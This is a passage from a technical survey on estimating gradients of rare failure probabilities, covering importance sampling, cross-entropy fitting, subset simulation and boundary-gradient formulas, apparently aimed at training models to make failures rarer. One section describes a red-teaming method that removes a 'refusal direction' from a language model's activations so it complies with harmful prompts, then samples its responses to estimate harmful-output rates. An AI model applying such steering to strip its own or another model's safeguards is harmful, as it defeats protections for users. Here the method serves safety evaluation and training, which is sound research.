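In the running example, this bound is about 178, while the true value is 4.23. Dupuis and colleagues call this Cramér–Rao type bound "rather useless" for rare events, because it grows as P^(−1/2). It uses only the variance of the score, so it must hold even for a score that takes the same very large value on every failure, which is impossible for a normally distributed score.

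A tighter bound uses more of the score's distribution. For any positive number α, Jensen's inequality gives the first step below. The last step holds because an average of positive terms over all outputs includes the failing ones:

exp(α × E[S | failure]) ≤ E[exp(αS) | failure] = E[exp(αS) × 1{failure}] / P ≤ E[exp(αS)] / P

Taking logarithms and dividing by α gives

d log P/dθ ≤ [H(α) + log(1/P)] / α, where H(α) = log E[exp(αS)]

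Dupuis and colleagues obtain this bound with a longer derivation. They compare the model at θ with the model at a slightly different parameter value, using the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. They then let the difference between the parameter values shrink to zero. Using −α in the same way gives a lower bound.

For a normal score with variance 1, H(α) = α²/2, so the right-hand side is α/2 + log(1/P)/α. Its minimum, at α = √(2 log(1/P)), is also √(2 log(1/P)). With P = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, the bound is 4.55. The published version of this example has 2 log(1/P) + 1 under the square root, which would give 4.66, but the paper's own condition for the best α leads to the formula without the + 1.

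| Gap b − μ | P | Cauchy–Schwarz bound | Rényi-based bound | True log-gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 27 | 3.64 | 3.28 |
| 4 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 178 | 4.55 | 4.23 |
| 5 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,870 | 5.49 | 5.19 |
| 6 | 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 31,800 | 6.44 | 6.16 |

As P falls by a factor of more than a million, the log-gradient less than doubles. The second bound is close here because the draws above b have the highest scores. Any other failure region with the same probability would have a smaller log-gradient for μ. If failures were equally common above and below zero, the log-gradient would be zero.

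The same bound holds for every failure with a given probability, so Dupuis and colleagues suggest using it to find parameters that hardly matter, without building a sampler for each kind of failure. But H(α) can be hard to estimate. In the running example, the draws that dominate E[exp(αS)] at the best α are around 4.55, so they are as rare as the failures. If the score never exceeds some number s, a looser bound is s × log(1/P) + √(2I × log(1/P)). For a given P, it depends only on s and I, and ordinary samples are enough to estimate I.

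### Two sources of failing texts

Two studies from 2026 developed ways to generate rare outputs from language models. Neither trained a model on its estimates, but their samples could supply the average score over failures.

Angell and colleagues compute a "refusal direction" as the difference between a model's average internal activations on 128 harmful prompts and on 128 harmless ones. Removing part of this direction from the activations makes the model more likely to comply. They use this unsafe model as the proposal, and keep it close to the original by blending the two models' token probabilities and by switching to the original model after a set number of tokens. They choose the strength of these three adjustments using 10% of the prompts, then draw 1,000 responses per prompt and compare the results with 10,000 plain samples. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities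 around 10⁻⁴.

These samples are well suited to estimating the gradient because the importance weight of each response is known. A trainer would multiply each failing response's score under the original model by its importance weight, sum the products, and divide by the sum of the failing responses' weights. This gives a self-normalised estimate of the gradient of the log failure probability. After each update, the trainer would need to check that the steered model still produces relevant failures, since its parameters change with those of the original model.

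Training would also need varied prompts. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, had a 5.0 × 10⁻¹² chance of answering one harmful request, but a 1.5 × 10⁻³ chance after another model reworded it. Plain sampling with 10,000 responses can check the second figure but not the first. They also warn that their automated judge makes mistakes. Training on its labels would lower the probability of the responses it flags, but not necessarily of the harmful ones it misses.

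Dorman and colleagues use a different method on TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories. Their rare outputs are continuations with an unusually high reading age on a standard readability index. To favour these, they multiply each text's probability by exp(k × index), where k sets the strength of the bias. They sample from this distribution by repeatedly cutting a continuation at a random point and letting the model write a new ending. They always accept the new text if its index is higher, and otherwise accept it with probability exp(−k × the drop in the index). They increase k gradually and combine the samples from all values of k to recover the original probabilities.

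They generated about 400 million tokens for each quantity they measured, the same budget as their plain sampling, and reached much further into the tail. A summary reports that 8 million generations reached texts with properties expected once in a hundred trillion samples. The estimates there are rough, since doubling the length of the sampling runs changed some of them by nearly their full size. The authors therefore think the estimates are probably right to within an order of magnitude.

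A trainer could estimate the gradient directly from texts sampled at one bias strength by keeping those whose index crosses the failure threshold and averaging their scores with weights proportional to exp(−k × index). This doesn't require an estimate of P, because the unknown constant that makes the biased probabilities sum to one cancels when the weighted sum is divided by the total weight. However, successive texts share their openings, so each adds less information than an independent sample would. Repeating the full procedure for 1,000 training steps would also take 400 billion tokens, although a trainer could save some of them by continuing from the previous step's texts.

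The method also needs a graded measure of failure. Dorman and colleagues warn that biasing towards a yes-or-no label is ineffective, because such a label has no intermediate values to guide the sampler towards failure. For unsafe text, they suggest a proxy such as the number of suspicious words. A trainer could use the proxy to find candidates and the actual safety label to decide which ones enter the gradient, but would still miss failures that biasing towards the proxy doesn't make more likely.

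## Where to sample so that the gradient has low variance

The gradient may be too noisy to train on, no matter how common the proposal makes failures. Its noise depends on how much the importance weights vary among failures and on how many parameters the model has.

### The variance of a reweighted gradient

Let q be the proposal, w = p/q the importance weight, and S the score function. Each draw adds w × 1{failure} × S to the estimate of ∇P. With many parameters, a convenient measure of noise is the sum of the variances of all components. For a single draw this is

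E_q[w² × 1{failure} × ‖S‖²] − ‖∇P‖²

Dividing by P² and rewriting the first term as an average over the original model's failures gives

E[(w/P) × ‖S‖² | failure] − ‖∇ log P‖²

The ratio w/P equals 1 for every failure under the ideal proposal for P, and its average over failures grows as the proposal gets worse. For the self-normalised log-gradient, which is the weighted average score among failures, the noise per draw in a large sample is

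E[(w/P) × ‖S − ∇ log P‖² | failure]

Here the score enters only through its spread around its own mean.

In the running example with proposal N(4, 1), w/P averages 5.5 over the failures. The squared relative error per draw is 4.5 for P, 4.2 for dP/dμ and 0.008 for the self-normalised log-gradient. Reaching a 1% relative error therefore takes about 45,000 draws for P, 42,000 for dP/dμ and 78 for the log-gradient.

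The log-gradient is much easier to estimate than P because it depends only on the average position of the failures. To estimate P, we need their total mass, which is uncertain because half of the draws miss the failure region and the weights of the rest vary widely. For example, a draw at 4.5 has about a seventh of the weight of a draw at 4. An error in the total mass cancels in the log-gradient, leaving only the error in the average position, which is small because the failures lie close together.

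### Bounded relative error

P falls during training, so a proposal should keep working as failures get rarer. An estimate has bounded relative error if its squared relative error per draw stays below a fixed limit as P goes to zero. Plain sampling lacks this property because its squared relative error per draw is about 1/P. The next table shows the running example with a normal proposal that is always centred on the threshold.

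| Gap b − μ | P | Error for P | Error for dP/dμ | Error for the log-gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 3.4 | 3.1 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.7 | 5.5 | 0.004 |
| 6 | 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.9 | 6.7 | 0.003 |

The errors are squared relative errors per draw. For P and dP/dμ, they grow roughly in proportion to the gap, so they are unbounded, but they only double while P falls by a factor of more than a million. This property is slightly weaker than bounded error and is called logarithmic efficiency. The error of the log-gradient shrinks as P falls, because the failures cluster closer to the threshold.

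A different proposal achieves bounded relative error for P as well. If x − 4 follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/4, every draw is a failure, and the weights hardly vary because the normal density falls off almost exponentially just above 4. The squared relative error for P drops from 4.5 to 0.010 and would be smaller still at a larger gap. This proposal requires knowing exactly where the failures begin, which is rarely possible with a neural network.

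### The noise from a million parameters

The problem is harder than an example with a single parameter suggests. Suppose the input has d independent coordinates, each normal with variance 1. The parameters are their means, all currently zero, and the model fails when the first coordinate is at least 4. The log-gradient is 4.23 for the first mean and zero for the others, so its squared length, the signal, is 17.9.

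For any coordinate other than the first, the score among failures has mean 0 and variance 1. With a proposal that shifts only the first coordinate to 4, each of the other coordinates adds about 5.5 to the squared noise per draw. With d parameters, the squared noise in an average of N draws is therefore about 5.5 × d/N, which equals the squared signal when N is about 0.31 × d. With a million parameters, it takes about 300,000 draws to reach a signal-to-noise ratio of one, where the estimated gradient typically points about 45 degrees away from the true one.

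A better proposal can help only so much. With exact samples of the failures, w/P is always 1, so each unrelated direction adds 1 instead of 5.5, and the requirement falls to about 56,000 draws. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no proposal can reduce the noise per draw below the square of E[‖S − ∇ log P‖ | failure]. With a million parameters, this limit is almost a million, so 56,000 draws is close to the minimum for this kind of estimate. Even when importance sampling makes up for the rarity of failures, the number of draws needed still grows with the number of parameters.

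The draws can be spread over many small steps. Movement along the true gradient grows in proportion to the number of steps, while random movement grows only with its square root. If the gradient changes little along the way, 3,000 steps with 100 draws each give the same ratio of true to random movement as one step with 300,000 draws. The noise also moves all the other parameters at random, which doesn't affect P in this example but would damage whatever the model had learned about its ordinary task.

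In a real network the scores of different parameters are correlated and vary in size, so the number of parameters is only a rough guide. A better guide is the total variance of the failing scores relative to the squared length of their mean. Training fewer parameters also helps, if the ones being trained can still prevent the failure. Training ten thousand means, including the first, would need only about 3,100 draws.

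### One proposal for P and its gradient

A trainer may need both P and its gradient, for instance to switch off a penalty once P reaches a target. Beh and Morio (2026), in *Optimal Importance Sampling Densities for Estimating Several Expectations at Once*, work out the best proposal for such combinations. The quantities to estimate are averages of functions ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on, and the user chooses how to combine their errors into one number. If a best proposal exists and the combined error is differentiable there, it generally has the form

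q(x) ∝ p(x) × √(ψ(x)ᵀ M ψ(x))

where the matrix M says how much each error matters. For a weighted sum of variances M is fixed in advance, and the result follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For other criteria, M depends on the errors that the proposal itself produces, so the user has to solve for both together.

Applied to P and one derivative D = dP/dθ, with the sum of the two squared relative errors as the criterion, the formula becomes

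q(x) ∝ p(x) × 1{failure} × √(1/P² + S(x)²/D²)

This is the distribution of the failures, tilted towards those with large scores. It depends on P and D, which are unknown, so in practice we would have to estimate them from a pilot sample.

Beh and Morio test this on a failure region with a curved edge. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normals, and failure occurs when x₁ ≥ 3 + x₂²/2. The parameter is the standard deviation of x₂, currently 1, and its score is x₂² − 1. P is 6.41 × 10⁻⁴ and its derivative is −5.01 × 10⁻⁴. The derivative is negative because a wider spread of x₂ makes the failure condition harder to meet. They compare four proposals, and the last column gives each one's combined error relative to the best.

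| Proposal | Squared relative error of P | Squared relative error of the derivative | Combined error relative to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact failure samples | 0 | 0.147 | 1.29 |
| Best for the derivative alone | Infinite | 0.056 | Infinite |
| Best for the sum of the variances | 0.010 | 0.106 | 1.02 |
| Best for both relative errors | 0.019 | 0.095 | 1 |

The infinite entry comes from failures near x₂ = 1 and x₂ = −1, where the score passes through zero. The best proposal for the derivative alone is proportional to p × |S| among failures, so it almost never samples there. These failures contribute almost nothing to the derivative, but they still count towards P. Their importance weights grow without limit near the two lines, fast enough to make the variance of the estimate of P infinite.

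Exact failure samples, by contrast, do nearly as well as the optimum. Across other edge curvatures and thresholds of 3 and 4, their combined error was 1.22 to 1.60 times the best. Developers can therefore choose the proposal to estimate P and reuse its draws for the gradient, which needs up to about 60% more samples than the optimum.

Minimising the sum of the variances also did well here, but only because P and the derivative were of similar size. Unlike relative errors, that sum depends on the parameter's units. If the units make the derivative 10 times larger, this proposal's combined error rises to 2.6 times the best, and if they make it 100 times larger, to 5.4 times.

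The same theory covers several failure modes. Beh and Morio show that for K modes, drawing equally from the failures of each keeps the worst squared relative error at or below K − 1, however rare the modes are. They test this on two modes with thresholds 3 and 4, whose probabilities are in the first two rows of the earlier table. At every angle between the two failure directions, the equal mixture was within 0.014% of the optimum. The proposal that minimises the sum of the variances was 30 to 43 times worse because it drew too few samples from the rarer mode. An equal mixture therefore suits an objective that sums the logarithms of the modes' probabilities, because that objective needs a good relative estimate of each one.

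Sampling from such a proposal is harder than writing down its formula. In a test on histograms with ten-dimensional inputs, 2,000 pilot draws were enough to learn weights within 0.15% of the optimum. But the samples had to come from an approximation built from normal distributions, which raised the final error by a factor of 1.3 to 1.9. With the pilot draws counted in the budget, the method beat plain sampling on only one of the error measures, and only at the largest budget. The error measures gave limited weight to the rarest cells, even though these were far rarer than the others, so plain sampling compared better here than it would for a rare failure alone.

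### Exponential tilting

Exponential tilting is the simplest way to build a proposal. It multiplies the original density by an exponential of some number s(x) that tends to be high for failures:

q(x) = p(x) × exp(k × s(x)) / Z(k)

Here k sets the strength of the tilt and Z(k) makes the density integrate to one. The importance weight is Z(k) × exp(−k × s(x)). Dorman and colleagues' sampler, which favours texts with a high reading age, uses this form.

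In the running example, tilting by s(x) = x turns N(0, 1) into N(k, 1), so k = 4 gives the proposal used so far. The best k is 4.12, but it only lowers the squared relative error of P from 4.51 to 4.47.

Structural engineers often use a similar proposal. They convert the inputs to independent standard normals, find the most probable failing input, and centre a standard normal distribution there (Dubourg, Deheeger and Sudret, 2011). In the running example this is again N(4, 1). Dubourg et al. warn that the method can lose accuracy when there is more than one such point. They instead fit a fast statistical model of the failure margin to a few evaluations, and sample inputs in proportion to p(x) times the predicted chance of failure. The importance weights correct for the choice of proposal, so errors in the fitted model make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, provided that the model assigns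 every failing input a nonzero chance of failure.

### The cross-entropy method

When nobody knows where the failures are, the cross-entropy method can find a proposal by repeated fitting. The user picks a family of distributions, such as normals, and looks for the member closest to the distribution of the failures in Kullback–Leibler divergence (Uribe, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2020, *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation*). This amounts to maximising the member's average log-density over the failures, which is maximum-likelihood fitting to weighted samples.

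Since the first draws contain no failures, the usual procedure works through easier events:

1. Draw from the current proposal and compute the failure margins.
2. Set a temporary threshold that the top 10% of draws exceed, or use zero if more than 10% already fail.
3. Fit the family to the draws above the threshold, using their importance weights.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches zero.

If the family in the running example is N(m, 1) and each fit is exact, m moves from 0 to 1.76, then 3.32, and finally 4.23. The last value equals the log-gradient because the fit sets m to the mean of x among failures, which is also d log P/dμ at μ = 0. The cross-entropy step and the training gradient are therefore the same weighted average here, but the cross-entropy step uses it to move the proposal towards the failures, while descent on log P uses it to move the model away from them.

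Fitting the variance as well as the mean seems like an obvious improvement, but it can be disastrous. The variance of x among failures is 0.047, so the method would aim at N(4.23, 0.047). For a normal proposal with mean a and variance v, the variance of the estimate of P involves

p(x)²/q(x) ∝ exp(−x² + (x − a)²/(2v))

If v is below 1/2, this grows without limit as x increases, so the variance is infinite. A small sample may not show the problem. Inputs above 5 account for 0.9% of the failures, but the fitted proposal produces one only about once in 6,000 draws. Most batches look precise and slightly underestimate P, but a rare draw has a very large weight.

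Beh and Morio found this infinite expected error in the step where the cross-entropy method estimates the covariance of the failing inputs. They tested a flat and a curved failure boundary, in 6 and 20 dimensions, with six error measures. In every case, sampling from the normal distribution that the method aims for gave an infinite expected error. Along any direction in which the failure region is unbounded, a normal proposal needs at least half the variance of the original distribution.

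The best normal proposal was exactly at that limit in all their tests. A variance of 0.6 instead of 0.5 was only 4 to 9% worse and left a safety margin. Even the best normal proposal had 1.6 to 3.6 times the risk of the optimal proposal, because a normal distribution can't reproduce the sharp jump at the failure boundary. Mixtures of a wide normal and a narrow one near the boundary closed between a third and three quarters of this gap. In the running example, a normal with variance 1/2 and mean 4.12 lowers the squared relative error of P from 4.5 to 2.9, so the gain from narrowing the proposal is small compared with the danger of narrowing it too far.

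Mixing in a broader distribution protects against extreme weights. If 10% of the draws come from N(4, 1), no failing draw can have a weight above 106 × P. Taking 10% from the original distribution instead also makes the variance finite, but only guarantees that weights stay below 10, or about 300,000 × P, which is too loose a bound to help much when failures are rare.

Uribe and colleagues note that importance weights often degenerate in high dimensions, leaving a few draws with nearly all the weight. Small errors in fitting the proposal are enough to cause this. If the proposal's mean is off by δ in a direction unrelated to failure, the average squared weight grows by a factor of exp(δ²), and these factors multiply across directions. Estimating d means from n independent samples gives a total squared error of about d/n, so the combined factor is about exp(d/n). With 1,000 dimensions and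 100 effective samples, it is about 22,000.

Uribe and colleagues report that the cross-entropy method had been limited to problems with about a hundred dimensions. They use gradients of a smoothed failure indicator to find the few directions that affect failure, then fit the proposal only in those directions and keep the original distribution in all the others. This prevents the importance weights from degenerating, but every parameter unrelated to failure still adds noise to the training gradient.

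### Splitting and subset simulation

Splitting methods reach the failures through a series of nested events, each easier than the next, and copy the samples that get furthest. In subset simulation, a version that engineers use, the events are usually thresholds on the failure margin. Eshra, Papakonstantinou and Nikbakht (2024), in *A direct importance sampling-based framework for rare event uncertainty quantification*, place it within a wider family of methods that write P as a product of ratios between successive distributions. For nested events F₁, F₂, …, Fₘ, where Fₘ is the failure itself,

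P = Pr(F₁) × Pr(F₂ | F₁) × … × Pr(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁)

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the log-gradient is a sum over levels. The term for level i has a simple form:

∇ log Pr(Fᵢ | Fᵢ₋₁) = E[S | Fᵢ] − E[S | Fᵢ₋₁]

In the running example, with thresholds that each keep a tenth of the samples until the last one, the exact values are:

| Threshold | Conditional probability | Mean score above the threshold | Term in the log-gradient |
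|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 0.1 | 1.755 | 1.755 |
| 2.33 | 0.1 | 2.665 | 0.910 |
| 3.09 | 0.1 | 3.367 | 0.702 |
| 3.72 | 0.1 | 3.959 | 0.592 |
| 4 | 0.317 | 4.226 | 0.267 |

When we add the terms, the intermediate means cancel and leave the mean score among failures. A trainer who needs only the log-gradient can therefore average the scores of the failing samples at the last level. The earlier levels are used to reach the failures and to estimate P. If the samples were independent and each level received a fifth of them, the squared relative error per draw would be about 190 for P and 0.04 for the log-gradient.

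In practice, the samples are not independent. To fill each level, the method starts Markov chains at the samples that passed the previous threshold. At each step, it proposes a small random change to a chain's current sample. It rejects the change if the new sample falls below the threshold or, with some probability, if the new sample is a less likely input. Successive samples are therefore correlated, as are chains that share an ancestor. If the correlation between neighbouring samples is 0.8 and decays geometrically, nine chain steps give about as much information as one independent sample. A million parameters would then need about 500,000 chain steps instead of 56,000 independent failures. Because of this correlation, the usual error formula also underestimates the noise, so repeating the entire simulation gives a safer estimate.

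Engineers already use these gradients to optimise designs. *Reliability-based design optimization using kriging surrogates and subset simulation* (Dubourg, Sudret and Bourinet, 2011) describes a method for minimising the cost of a structure while keeping its failure probability below a limit. The method runs subset simulation on a fast approximate model of the failure margin and computes the gradient from the same samples, so the gradient needs no further simulation runs. For the version of the gradient that handles subset simulation's levels, the paper cites Song and colleagues (2009).

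Their method requires every design variable to be a parameter of the input distribution. They suggest treating a deterministic variable as random with a small variance, which would turn a parameter that moves the failure boundary into one with a score function. But if the added noise has standard deviation σ, the score has standard deviation 1/σ, so reducing the noise to approximate the original problem more closely makes the gradient noisier.

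### Keeping the proposal out of the gradient

The proposal often depends on the model's parameters θ. For example, Angell and colleagues' unsafe proposal is a steered copy of the model under test. Automatic differentiation may then include θ's effect on the proposal as well as on the model, which usually makes the gradient wrong.

Suppose the proposal in the running example is N(μ + 4, 1), so that it moves with μ. At μ = 0 it is the familiar N(4, 1), but the answer depends on what the software differentiates:

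| What the software differentiates | Average estimate of dP/dμ, divided by P |
|---|---|
| The original density p only | 4.23 |
| The densities p and q, with the draws held fixed | 4 |
| The densities p and q, and the draws as functions of μ | 0 |

Only the first row is correct. In the second, the software includes the change in q's density but omits the change in which draws q produces. In the third, p, q and the draws all shift together, so the weights don't change, and the indicator's derivative misses the draws that cross the threshold.

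To fix this, we treat both the draws and the values of q as constants when differentiating, which programmers call stopping the gradient. This doesn't bias the gradient, because the expected value of the weighted average is P for every valid proposal q. Keeping the derivative of q's density and adding the missing score-function term for the draws would give the same estimate, because the two contributions cancel for each draw.

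The proposal can still have its own training objective, such as minimising the variance of the estimate or, as in the cross-entropy method, the proposal's divergence from the distribution of failures. It should never be trained to lower the estimate of P, because the easiest way to do that is to stop sampling failures, which makes the estimate zero without changing the true P.

### Rare events in reinforcement learning

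In reinforcement learning, the rare event is often something in the environment, such as a gust of wind, and a simulator lets the developer make it more common. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) studies a simulator in which the developer can change only the rate of the rare event. In each state, the event occurs with known probability ε, which the simulator raises to ε̂. The importance weight is ε/ε̂ when the event happens and (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) when it doesn't.

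Their algorithm adjusts ε̂ while it learns. It keeps running estimates of how much the rare event and the normal transitions each contribute to the expected future reward, and sets ε̂ to the rare event's share of the total. Lower and upper limits on ε̂ keep both kinds of transition occurring. If failures were the only source of reward and could only follow the rare event, this rule would raise ε̂ to its upper limit at the last step where the event can happen.

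The experiments estimate the value of a fixed policy and don't improve the policy. In the first experiment, each randomly generated environment had ten normal states and a rare event with probability 0.001 and a very large reward. Averaged over 70 runs, the algorithm did about as well as an earlier method that needs full knowledge and control of all transition probabilities. Both did better than standard temporal-difference learning, which updates each state's value from the estimated value of the next state, even though the standard method used 2,300 times as many simulated steps.

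The other experiment simulated a telecommunications network linking ten cities, in which each link fails about once every 1,460 days and undelivered traffic incurs large penalties. The algorithm settled on sampling failures at a rate of about one per link every 54 days. Its estimates converged quickly, while the standard method's varied widely and took much longer to reach the same value. Frank and colleagues needed only the rate of link failures, not a model of how traffic responds to them.

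Other forms of temporal-difference learning work better on rare events, even if the event rate isn't changed. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* analyses a least-squares version on finite-state Markov chains, and proves that it can reach a given relative accuracy far more efficiently than averaging the outcomes of complete runs. Like splitting, this method can combine estimates from separate stages of the path to a rare event, so it doesn't need many complete paths.

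*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) trains the policy and the proposal at the same time, in order to improve the policy as well as evaluate it. The proposal is a distribution over environment variables that are random in the real world but controllable in a simulator, such as wind that could crash a helicopter. The paper proves that the method converges to a locally optimal policy, and in its experiments the method learned better and faster than a standard policy-gradient method. Training both together matters because a policy that has learned to handle one kind of wind may still crash in another, and the proposal then has to sample that other kind more often.

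## Exact gradients when the parameters move the failure boundary

When θ changes which inputs fail and the input distribution stays fixed, as with b in the running example, P changes only because some inputs cross the failure boundary. The gradient therefore depends only on the inputs at the boundary and has an exact formula.

### The boundary gradient

Suppose a small parameter change dθ raises the margin of an input x by ∇θg · dθ, where ∇θg is the gradient of the margin with respect to the parameters. Inputs whose margin was just below zero now fail. Their total probability is the density of the margin at zero times the average rise among inputs there. Writing f for the density of the margin, this gives the boundary gradient:

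∇P(θ) = f(0) × E[∇θg(x; θ) | g(x; θ) = 0]

In the running example, the margin x − b is normal with mean −4 and variance 1, so its density at zero is φ(4) = 1.34 × 10⁻⁴. The derivative of the margin with respect to b is −1 for every input. Their product is −1.34 × 10⁻⁴, which matches the exact value. Dividing by P gives the log-gradient, −4.23.

The same gradient can be written as an integral over the boundary surface:

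∇P(θ) = ∫ p(x) × ∇θg / ‖∇ₓg‖ dS, taken over all x with g(x; θ) = 0

Here p is the input density, and ∇ₓg is the gradient of the margin with respect to the input. The ratio ∇θg / ‖∇ₓg‖ is the distance the boundary moves per unit of parameter change. If the margin rises steeply with the input, a given change in the margin moves the boundary only slightly. In the running example, the boundary is the single point x = b, ‖∇ₓg‖ is 1, and the integral is again −φ(4).

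Uryas'ev (1994), in *Derivatives of probability functions and integrals over sets given by inequalities*, gives a general formula for regions defined by several inequalities. The formula sums an integral over the region's surface and one over its volume. The volume integral accounts for parameters that change the density, so it is zero when the input distribution is fixed. The working paper *Differentiation Formula for Integrals over Sets Given by Inequalities* proves such a formula to optimise the inspection of components.

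The surface formula assumes that the inputs have a density and that ∇ₓg is not zero on the boundary. Ordinary draws cannot give a direct estimate of either version, because almost none land exactly on the boundary. Averaging over draws in a thin band around the boundary amounts to smoothing the failure indicator, which introduces bias. The next three approaches avoid smoothing.

### Conditional Monte Carlo

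Conditional Monte Carlo samples all but one of the random quantities and integrates over the last one analytically. For independent standard normal inputs, it can integrate along a fixed direction u of length 1:

1. Draw x and remove its component along u, which leaves z.
2. Find the distance t at which z + tu starts to fail, using a root-finding method such as bisection.
3. Record 1 − Φ(t), the probability of failure given z.
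4. Record its gradient, φ(t) × ∇θg / ⟨∇ₓg, u⟩, evaluated at the boundary point z + tu.
5. Average both records over many draws.

Step 4 uses the implicit function theorem. As θ changes, t changes so that the margin at z + tu stays at zero, which gives ∇θg + ⟨∇ₓg, u⟩ × ∇t = 0. Solving for ∇t and applying the chain rule to 1 − Φ(t) gives the formula. In the running example, u is the only direction and t is always 4, so a single draw gives both P and dP/db exactly.

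The formula assumes that each line crosses the boundary once, from safe to failing. Simulation researchers call this approach smoothed perturbation analysis. *A New Unbiased Stochastic Derivative Estimator for Discontinuous Sample Performances* (Peng, Fu and colleagues, 2018) notes that the right quantity to condition on generally depends on the problem, and that the method may need extra simulation.

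If no good direction is known, one can search along random rays from the mean. A standard normal vector with d coordinates has a uniformly random direction v and an independent length, which follows the chi distribution with d degrees of freedom. Van Ackooij and Henrion (2013), in *Gradient formulae for nonlinear probabilistic constraints with Gaussian and Gaussian-like distributions*, use this fact to estimate a probability and its gradient from the same rays. For each ray, they solve g(ρv; θ) = 0 for the distance to failure ρ, usually with a few steps of Newton's method. In terms of the failure probability, the ray contributes

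χ(ρ) × ∇θg / ⟨∇ₓg, v⟩

to the gradient, where χ is the density of the length and both gradients are evaluated at ρv. A ray that never reaches a failure contributes zero. In the running example, half of the rays point right and contribute −2φ(4), and the others contribute nothing, so the average is −φ(4).

The theorem requires the margin to be convex in the input and negative at the mean. It also limits how fast ∇θg may grow far from the mean, unless the safe region is bounded. Convexity ensures that a ray from the mean crosses the boundary at most once, and it keeps the denominator ⟨∇ₓg, v⟩ at or above −g(0; θ)/ρ, which is positive. Without convexity, a ray can enter and leave several failure regions. The formula still works if we sum the contributions from all crossings and take the absolute value of each denominator. But rays that graze a curved region have denominators close to zero, which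 can make the variance infinite.

Random rays also work poorly when there are many inputs. Suppose the running example has 99 additional standard normal inputs that don't affect failure. The table gives the squared relative error of dP/db for one line or ray:

| Search direction | Squared relative error |
|---|---|
| Fixed, along the input that causes failure | 0 |
| Fixed, 20 degrees away from it | 4.4 |
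| Fixed, 45 degrees away from it | 240 |
| Random rays from the mean | 6,000 |

With 100 inputs, the length of a random draw is nearly always close to 10, so integrating over the length removes little of the randomness. Whether a draw fails still depends almost entirely on its direction. With only two inputs, random rays would have an error of 6.3. The errors for fixed directions don't depend on the number of inputs, so finding a direction in which failures are close is worthwhile.

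### The generalised likelihood-ratio method

A change of variables can move the parameter from the failure condition into the density. In the running example, the margin y = x − b has density φ(y + b), and failure means y ≥ 0. The score, which is the derivative of the log density with respect to b, is −(y + b) = −x. So dP/db is the average of −x × 1{x ≥ 4}.

For most models, nobody can write down the required change of variables. Peng and colleagues' generalised likelihood-ratio method gets the same kind of estimate without one. When the margin is a single number and the input distribution is fixed, the method picks one input coordinate, x₁, and uses

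∇P = E[1{failure} × ω(x)], with ω(x) = −(1/p) × ∂/∂x₁ [p × ∇θg / (∂g/∂x₁)]

This works because integration by parts turns an average over the boundary into an average over failures, so there is no need to locate the boundary. For example, on a line parallel to the x₁ axis where every input beyond a point t fails, the line's contribution to the boundary gradient is the value of the square bracket at t. The density falls to zero far away, so this value equals minus the integral of the bracket's derivative over the failing inputs beyond t. Peng and colleagues derive the general formula by smoothing the indicator, integrating by parts and letting the smoothing width shrink to zero, so the final estimate has no smoothing bias.

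In the running example, ω(x) = −x, so the squared relative error is the same as for dP/dμ under both plain sampling and the proposal N(4, 1). The average of ω over failures gives the log-gradient.

Peng and colleagues tested the method on an investor who borrows money and must be able to repay it. They estimated how the probability of repayment changes with the share of capital invested in bonds, using a million simulations per method:

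| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised likelihood ratio | 1.46 | 0.006 |
| Smoothing, width 0.1 | 1.77 | 0.003 |
| Smoothing, width 0.01 | 1.47 | 0.010 |
| Finite difference, step 0.1 | 3.49 | 0.005 |
| Finite difference, step 0.01 | 1.62 | 0.009 |

The exact derivative is 1.465. The other methods had a large bias with the wide setting and more noise with the narrow one. But the probability of repayment was about 5%, so this did not test rare events.

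The same idea can estimate the density f(0) in the boundary gradient. *Density Estimation by Monte Carlo and Quasi-Monte Carlo* (2021) gives conditions under which such an estimate is unbiased and has finite variance. It also notes that sometimes no choice of input coordinate meets these conditions.

The method has serious limitations for neural networks. It requires g to be twice continuously differentiable, which rules out ReLU activations, whose slope jumps. It also divides by ∂g/∂x₁. If the margin rises and then falls as x₁ increases, this derivative passes through zero, and |ω| typically grows as one over the square of the distance to that point. The average of |ω| is then infinite, which violates one of the method's conditions. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their integrability conditions generally cannot be checked in practice.

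*Generalizing the Generalized Likelihood Ratio Method Through a Push-Out Leibniz Integration Approach* (Ren and Fu, 2025) extends the method to changes of variables that exist only locally and allows the range of the new variables to depend on the parameter. This leaves a surface integral in the estimate, which may require additional simulation.

### Sampling the boundary itself

If the boundary consists of known flat pieces, we can sample it directly. Xian, Cheung and Su (2025), in *Surface decomposition method for sensitivity analysis of first-passage dynamic reliability*, do this for structures that respond linearly to random shaking, such as a building frame in an earthquake. The structure fails if any monitored response exceeds its limit at any time step. Each combination of response and time step has its own flat boundary at a known distance β from the mean. Their method repeats these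 steps:

1. Pick one flat boundary, with probability proportional to the chance of failing beyond it.
2. Draw a standard normal input and project it onto that boundary, by setting its component perpendicular to the boundary to β.
3. Check that no other limit is exceeded there. If one is, the point lies inside the failure region and contributes zero.
4. Otherwise, multiply φ(β) by the distance the boundary moves per unit of parameter change, and divide by the probability of picking this boundary.

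The gradient is the average of these contributions. The running example has one flat boundary at β = 4, so every draw gives exactly −φ(4).

Xian and colleagues report that the method typically needs 100 to 1,000 evaluations of the failure condition. It can reuse them for every parameter, so adding parameters doesn't require more evaluations. One test involved an oscillator with 1,000 random inputs and failure probabilities as low as 4 × 10⁻⁹. But projecting onto the boundary is this easy only when the boundary is flat and its equation is known. For a neural network, each projection would need its own search.

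### The first-order reliability approximation

The first-order reliability method needs only one boundary point. After converting the inputs to independent standard normals, it finds the failing input x\* closest to the mean and replaces the boundary with the flat surface that touches it there. If x\* is at distance β, then

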